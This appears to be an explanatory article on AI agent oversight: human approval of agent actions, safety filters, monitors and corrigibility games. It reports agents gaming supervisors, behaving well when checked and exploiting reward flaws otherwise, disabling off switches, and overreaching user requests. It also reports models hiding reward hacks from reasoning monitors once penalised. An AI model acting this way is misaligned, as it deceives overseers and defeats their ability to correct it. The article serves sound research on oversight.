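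Plainer descriptions of actions may help human reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions described in everyday language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these, compared with a miss rate of 86% for Anthropic's testers. They also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required.

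The two studies are not directly comparable. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions. Much of the overreach was also mild: 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan mainly wanted to know whether people do better when they set rules beforehand. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the people who decided on every action. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment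 had ended, and the group answered questions only where its own rules said "ask". Only the 16 "never" rules worked as bans, since an "ask" rule postpones the decision and constrains the agent only if the person later says no.

Asking participants fewer questions did not improve their answers either. In a third group, a model handled the routine actions, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and participants approved 46.1% of the overreach. Eighteen prompts are too few to test for fatigue, but the result suggests that fatigue is not the whole problem. In interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found other possible reasons for repeated approval, including habit and the need to keep work moving. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

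People can also examine an agent's work and still be wrong about it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made a check fail, but when the checks passed they often missed it and were still highly confident. Some ran general tests that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it, so they would have looked diligent in a log of their activity.

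These differences between reviewers greatly affect how many violations the payments assistant executes. Suppose the filter blocks high-risk payments, allows low-risk ones and asks a reviewer about medium-risk ones. It then asks about 192 payments per 1,000 invoices, 32 of which are real violations. A reviewer who catches 90% of those violations reduces the number executed from 40 to about 11. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces it only to about 36.

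### Replacing the reviewer or supporting the reviewer

One response to this evidence is to ask people less and let software decide more. OpenAI did this with its programming agent Codex, which runs most actions inside a sandbox and needs permission for anything that reaches outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that now gives or refuses this permission. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three reached the user.

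The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the agent may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system does not guarantee security, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox.

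Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, take the opposite approach and ask what a person would need in order to oversee an agent well. Their report for the research institute Data & Society names four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its output;
- control over what it may access and do;
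- intervention early enough to prevent the harm.

They argue that the first three make the fourth possible, but that builders tend to provide only the fourth, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A complete record is no substitute for that account. In one example, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question.

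Passi and Singh base their account on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test there, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was within the permitted error, but the researchers later discovered that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, one that happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", but a person asked to approve the final figure would have had no reason to object.

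On this view, a prompt that reads "Approve payment of $4,200?" gives the owner of the payments assistant the appearance of control. To decide well, the approver would need to know that the assistant sometimes confuses suppliers with similar names, see whether this payee is on the approved list, and be able to stop the payment before the bank sends it. Passi and Singh also ask organisations that deploy agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt the work. Otherwise, the reviewer is mainly there to take the blame when something goes wrong.

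Their evidence is qualitative and comes largely from one laboratory, so it cannot show how far the miss rate would fall if a company followed this advice. But it suggests that the 13.6% in Anthropic's study reflects the particular kind of prompt people were answering, rather than a fixed limit on human review. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

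## How a learning agent responds to being overseen

Miss rates and false-block rates describe how a layer of oversight treats the actions an agent proposes. Calculations with these rates usually assume that the proposals stay the same, but a learning agent may change what it proposes. It may come to rely on a filter, ignore it or learn to get round it, and a layer that its designers intended as a constraint can end up working as part of the objective.

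### A budget that counts executed violations

With a budget of 0.05 violations per invoice and no other oversight, the payments assistant pays a quarter of its invoices at once. Suppose its owner adds a monitor and blocks every payment that the monitor flags. It flags 90% of the payments that would break the rule, and no others. A blocked payment earns 0, so paying at once now earns, on average,

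0.8 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.18 × 0 = 8.2

This is still more than the 6 for verifying, so the assistant's behaviour depends on which violations the budget counts.

If the budget counts executed violations, paying every invoice at once causes only 0.02 violations per invoice, well within the limit, so the assistant always pays at once. Attempted violations rise from 0.05 to 0.20 per invoice, while executed violations fall from 0.05 to 0.02. If the budget counts attempted violations instead, the assistant still pays only a quarter of its invoices at once. Attempted violations stay at 0.05 per invoice, executed violations fall to 0.005, and the reward is 6.55 per invoice.

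The owner may reasonably prefer the first arrangement, which earns 1.65 more per invoice and has fewer executed violations than before monitoring began. But its safety depends on the monitor. If the monitor fails for a week, the assistant breaks the rule on 20% of invoices, four times the budget, while the assistant with a budget for proposals stays at 5%.

A weaker monitor may not reduce executed violations at all. The table shows the best policy when the budget counts executed violations.

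| Share of violations blocked | Invoices paid at once | Attempts per 1,000 invoices | Executed violations per 1,000 | Reward per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 100% | 200 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 100% | 200 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 200 | 0 | 8.0 |

Up to 75%, the assistant responds to every improvement in the monitor by paying more invoices without checking them. The owner gets more reward, but the number of violations does not change.

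For the assistant, the 90% filter works like a penalty. Each attempted violation has a 90% chance of losing the reward of 10, so the average penalty is 9. Verifying is only worthwhile when the penalty exceeds 20, so the filter stops most violations but doesn't discourage the assistant from attempting them.

### Actions that something else may change

All of this assumes an assistant that finds the best policy given the filter. Whether a real learner does so depends on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt study the question with their model of oversight as part of the environment. They call it a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP), and it adds to an ordinary MDP the probability that action a takes effect in state s under policy π:

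P_A(a | π, s)

Without oversight, this is simply π(a | s).

Researchers have several definitions of the best policy, which all agree in an ordinary MDP but lead to different behaviour in a MAMDP.

Reward maximisation selects the policy with the highest return after all interventions. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour those that score well, whatever the reason. The resulting policy takes full account of its overseers' interventions.

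Bellman optimality is the basis of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value Q of each action in each state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here R is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. The equation does not include P_A, so its solution is the best policy for a world without oversight. The agent therefore proposes actions as though nobody would change them.

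A related definition replaces the maximum with the value of whatever the agent does next:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ Q(s′,a′) ]

The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q. In a MAMDP, a′ could be either the action that the policy proposes or the action that takes effect. Under the first reading, which Langlois and Everitt call the virtual policy value, the agent ignores oversight just as Q-learning does. Under the second, which they call the empirical policy value, the agent takes later interventions into account but still chooses its present action as if nobody could block it. In some environments, no policy satisfies the empirical version.

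Suppose a filter blocks half of the payments assistant's immediate payments. Proposing one then earns 5 on average, so a reward maximiser switches to verifying, which earns 6. A Q-learner that records executed actions learns that an immediate payment earns 10 when it takes effect, so it keeps proposing them and earning 5 on average. If the owner changed one line of logging code so that the same Q-learner recorded the actions it proposed, the filter would become part of the environment and the assistant would learn to verify.

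Q-learning's indifference to oversight is also conditional. The proof requires every action to take effect again and again in every state, which a permanent ban prevents. Langlois and Everitt note that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this either, since the overseer may block the exploratory actions.

### Ignoring the overseer or fooling it

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

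For each algorithm, all 100 training runs led to the same policy. The last column follows from the rewards and from a rule that, 10% of the time, sends the agent to the place it did not choose. Sarsa is an algorithm based on policy values.

| Algorithm | Choice | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
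| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa always went where the supervisor would intervene, while empirical Sarsa avoided that place. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation but exploits the flawed reward in the real environment. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be the most desirable, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

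The experiment distinguishes two ways an agent can escape intervention. The agent can move towards situations with less oversight, as empirical Sarsa did, or shape its policy so that the overseer does not intervene. Reward maximisation gives an agent an incentive to do both, but Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give it no incentive to do either.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong started this line of research in 2016 with "safely interruptible" agents. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one, and showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore such interruptions while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to interventions of any kind, including those that depend on the agent's policy. They also correct other researchers' guess that an algorithm's response to interventions depends on whether it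 learns only from its current policy's behaviour. Virtual Sarsa learns this way and still ignores interventions.

An algorithm that disregards a supervisor's changes to its actions also disregards changes caused by damage to itself. In one of two further tests on small grids, an agent could press a button to disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made most of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests only by deciding beforehand which changes to record as part of the environment.

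Langlois and Everitt did not test language models, so the resemblance between current language-model training and their reward-maximising case is an inference. Developers commonly train tool-using models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make the model's outputs, in this case its proposed actions, more likely when a high reward follows. If a filter operates during training, its refusals affect the reward, and the model will tend to learn whichever proposals earn a high reward after the filter has acted. If developers add the filter only after training, it does not affect what the model learns in training, although the model may still react to a refusal.

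### Training with the filter in place

One might expect a filter to hold back learning, since it stops the agent from trying things. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a good enough filter costs nothing in the long run. They consider tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter, and define a perfect filter by two conditions. Within the region from which the agent can stay safe for ever, the filter

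- turns every proposal into an action that keeps the agent in that region, and
- leaves a proposal alone if it already does so.

The best return an agent can get with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. No policy can do better, because the executed behaviour is safe whatever the agent proposes. And the agent can reproduce any safe policy by proposing its actions, which the filter lets through unchanged. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges here, because the filtered environment is itself an MDP.

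The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe region, that the environment does not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists and stays in place after training. It covers the agent's long-run return but not how quickly the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated the car trying to stop after each proposed action, and approved the action only if the car could stop. Over five training runs per task, this filter allowed no violations. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned at least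 as much reward as policies trained with an ordinary algorithm or with CPO. In the circle task, training with the simulating filter was also faster, perhaps because the car spent less time on crashes.

The theorem guarantees the behaviour of the agent and the filter together. An agent that proposes a dangerous action and has it corrected receives the same reward as one that proposes the safe action itself, so training does not favour the safe proposal.

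Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what this means when the filter is gone. They trained PPO controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight. The drone had to stay inside an area slightly smaller than the path, so following the path perfectly would break the limits. Their full method filters every action during training and starts each episode from a state that the filter can keep safe. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action:

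reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)²

The table compares this method with training without a filter. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return when tested with the filter | Return when tested without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
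| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

With α at 0.1 or 1, the controllers flew well with the filter but were almost useless without it. They had learned to leave part of the flying to the filter. With α at 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, although results without it varied widely. The heavier penalty reduced violations in the unfiltered tests but did not eliminate them. No controller broke a limit in tests with the filter on.

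Adding the filter to a controller trained without one lowered its return from 222 to 200 and made the drone fly jerkily because the controller kept proposing moves that the filter corrected. On a real drone, training with the filter and α = 1 raised the return from 264 to 316 out of a possible 375. In the main simulation, each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the controllers needed fewer steps.

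The correction penalty makes a constraint part of the objective as well. The filter still enforces the limits, but the controller also learns to stay within them because each correction is penalized.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, leave out this penalty. They argue that a policy trained for both safety and reward receives conflicting updates, so their policy learns from the task reward alone while a separate learned filter handles safety. One neural network in the filter estimates the worst violation that will follow an action, and another adjusts the proposed action as little as it can to keep that estimate at a safe level.

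The method was applied to a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. In the walking task, 99.95% of runs were safe, compared with 80% without a filter, and the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return. In a harder task, something pushed the robot towards the protected area. The filter raised the share of safe runs from 22% to 85%, but the return fell by about a third because the robot sometimes let itself fall away from the area instead of keeping its balance.

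Training through the filter improved both return and safety here too. In the car-and-circle task, a policy trained without the filter and then combined with it earned a return of 9.0, and 98.4% of its runs were safe, compared with 19.2 and 100% for the full method. A perfect filter would have prevented the loss of safety, but a learned filter makes mistakes, and it has more chances to make them when the policy proposes more dangerous actions. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee, since the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies only to the perfect filter that theirs approximates.

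The drone results suggest a way to settle the disagreement over the correction penalty. While the filter stayed on, changing α from 0.1 to 10 moved the return by less than four points, much less than the variation between test flights. A designer who is sure the filter will always be there can omit the penalty, but there is a strong reason to include it if the filter might fail.

### Agents that react to a block

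A language model agent can respond to a filter without learning to do so during training, because it can read the refusal and decide what to try next. Ray studied this in *What Can Be Enforced?* by rerunning a 7-billion-parameter agent, without training it, on the user tasks and attacks of the AgentDojo benchmark. A language model judge scored each tool call before it took effect, and Ray compared two such judges over 949 episodes each.

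| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Filter with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Filter with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The stricter filter prevented 41 attacks but also kept the agent from completing about 70 tasks. The agent still completed a perhaps surprising number of tasks, given that this filter blocked more than three quarters of all calls. The other filter reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

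Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without each filter and compared the results task by task. For the strict filter, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off, but 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lenient filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. If the agent had proposed the same actions in both runs, a filter could only have blocked attacks. Ray concludes that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. Random differences between runs may explain some of these cases, particularly for the lenient filter, where the two numbers are close.

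A small theoretical example in the same paper shows why logs of an unfiltered agent cannot predict such effects. Two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and the same judge has the same error rates on both. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent therefore needs more intervention to keep it safe, which can be discovered only by blocking an action.

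The best filter for an agent that reacts therefore has to look ahead. Let p be the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule, w the cost of blocking a permitted action, and λ a multiplier for violations. Ray shows that the filter should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where Γ is the extra future cost that follows a block compared with letting the action through. If a block has no effect on the future, Γ is zero and only the current action matters. If a block tends to provoke worse proposals, Γ is positive and the filter should be slower to use it.

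Ray works through a case with two steps. The first proposal receives a high risk score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The others receive a low score, and 20% of them are violations. Allowing a proposal ends the episode, and blocking the first leads to a second. The second proposal always receives the same score, but its true risk is 60% if the filter blocked a high-scoring first proposal and 2% if it blocked a low-scoring one. To keep the chance of a violation at 5%, a filter that also uses the first score at the second step blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per episode, while a filter that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86. The better filter has to randomize, as the payments assistant did, by choosing between two fixed rules at the start of each episode.

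These findings matter to anyone buying a filter. Ray recommends that developers report whether the agent can tell that a filter blocked it, and publish paired runs with and without the filter as well as error rates on a fixed set of actions.

### When a monitor's output becomes a training signal

A developer can use a monitor in training by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward each time the monitor flags bad behaviour. The drone experiment suggests that this can improve behaviour, but its filter used an accurate model of the drone's motion and could measure how far each action was from a safe one. Most monitors of language models rely on fallible judgement, so the result may not carry over to them.

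The payments assistant shows what can go wrong. Suppose half the invoices come from suppliers whose violations the monitor always recognises, and half from suppliers whose violations it recognises only half the time. At first the assistant pays everyone at once. The owner then subtracts 20 for every block. Paying the well-monitored suppliers at once now earns 4 on average, so the assistant starts verifying their invoices. Paying the others at once still earns 7, so the assistant keeps doing it.

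| Per 1,000 invoices | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted violations | 200 | 100 |
| Blocked | 150 | 50 |
| Executed | 50 | 50 |
| Share of attempts that the monitor missed | 25% | 50% |

The number of blocks falls by two thirds, but exactly as many violations take effect as before, because the penalty removed only violations that the monitor was already stopping. The monitor now catches a smaller share of the assistant's violations, so it is a worse guide to the assistant's behaviour, even though nobody changed it.

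Google found a similar pattern. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from the safety report that Google published with the model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

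If hacks increased in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating far less.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

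OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had reported the same problem in 2025. They penalised a reasoning model for thoughts that a monitor identified as cheating, and under strong enough pressure the model kept cheating without writing about it.

Despite these results, training on a monitor can still work. In the payments example, the penalty halved the number of attempts, and a penalty above 30 would have made the assistant verify every invoice. The owner's mistake would be to use the number of blocks both to train the assistant and to judge whether the training had worked. A separate audit of executed payments would have shown no improvement. Keeping a monitor out of training preserves it as a source of evidence, but the developer then has to find another way to reduce the behaviour it detects.

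### Giving the agent a reason to ask

The approaches described so far make the agent ignore oversight or limit how it adapts. A designer can instead arrange the agent's incentives so that it has its own reasons to accept oversight. AI researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses a one-off choice about whether to allow a shutdown. The agent lets a person switch it off if it is uncertain about its goal and it treats the person's decision as information about that goal.

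*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series of decisions. At each step, an existing agent, which stays unchanged, proposes an action. A learned layer on top of it chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while a human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action takes effect.

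The main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in some state. Under two assumptions, if the switch does not reduce the agent's expected return, it does not reduce the human's either, so the agent can gain autonomy only where this does not harm the human.

The first assumption is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a single function Φ of both players' policies, and whenever one player changes policy, that player's return changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's return then has the form

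V_H = Φ + U_H

where U_H depends only on the agent's policy. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call "ask-burden", is that U_H does not fall when the agent stops asking. The proof takes two steps. If the agent's return does not fall when it starts to play, Φ has not fallen. Since U_H has not fallen either, neither has their sum, which is the human's return.

The guarantee depends almost entirely on whether these assumptions hold. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, but this makes the guarantee nearly a tautology, because anything good for the agent is then good for the human by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as specifications for a designer to meet, not as facts about agents in general. They also prove weaker versions of the guarantee. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at any step, the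 human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 this bound is 40, so even small differences in reward can make it too large to offer much reassurance.

A further proof covers the case where both players share a reward that subtracts a penalty for each violation and a small amount for each question and each review. If some pair of policies avoids all violations, then one such pair does so with the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce the deductions for oversight further by changing only their own policy without causing violations.

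The payments assistant's willingness to ask before paying depends on how reliably the reviewer catches violations. Suppose a violation costs the assistant and its owner 20, and asking and reviewing each cost 0.5. With a 0.2 chance of a violation, paying without asking costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks and the reviewer catches 90% of violations, the average cost is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so both the assistant and its owner prefer asking. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the cost is about 4.5, and an assistant that shares its owner's interests should stop asking.

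Even with the good reviewer, the owner and the assistant may fail to reach the better outcome. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5 and achieves nothing if the owner never reviews, and reviewing is equally pointless if the assistant never asks. "Never ask, never review" is stable because neither can improve the outcome by changing alone. Players who learn separately in a potential game are guaranteed to settle into some stable arrangement, but it may not be the safe one.

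In the experiments, learning found safe arrangements. One experiment used a grid where a route that had been safe during the original agent's training now ran through lava. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the human picked a random move that avoided immediate danger, without knowing where the goal was. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening in about 28% of steps. This suggests that an overseer can be useful without being as capable as the agent.

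The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives incomplete instructions for using tools, such as a request to place a first trade without saying what to buy. Over ten training runs, the assistant learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model played the human, and oversight in a risky situation always prevented the violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method still needs testing with real people.

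The game also gives the human no way to intervene when the agent chooses to play. Overman and Bayati omitted this to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring. They present the method as an addition to external controls for agents that may be trying to subvert oversight. In the payments example, a filter on the bank interface would still stop a forbidden payment that the assistant decided not to ask about.
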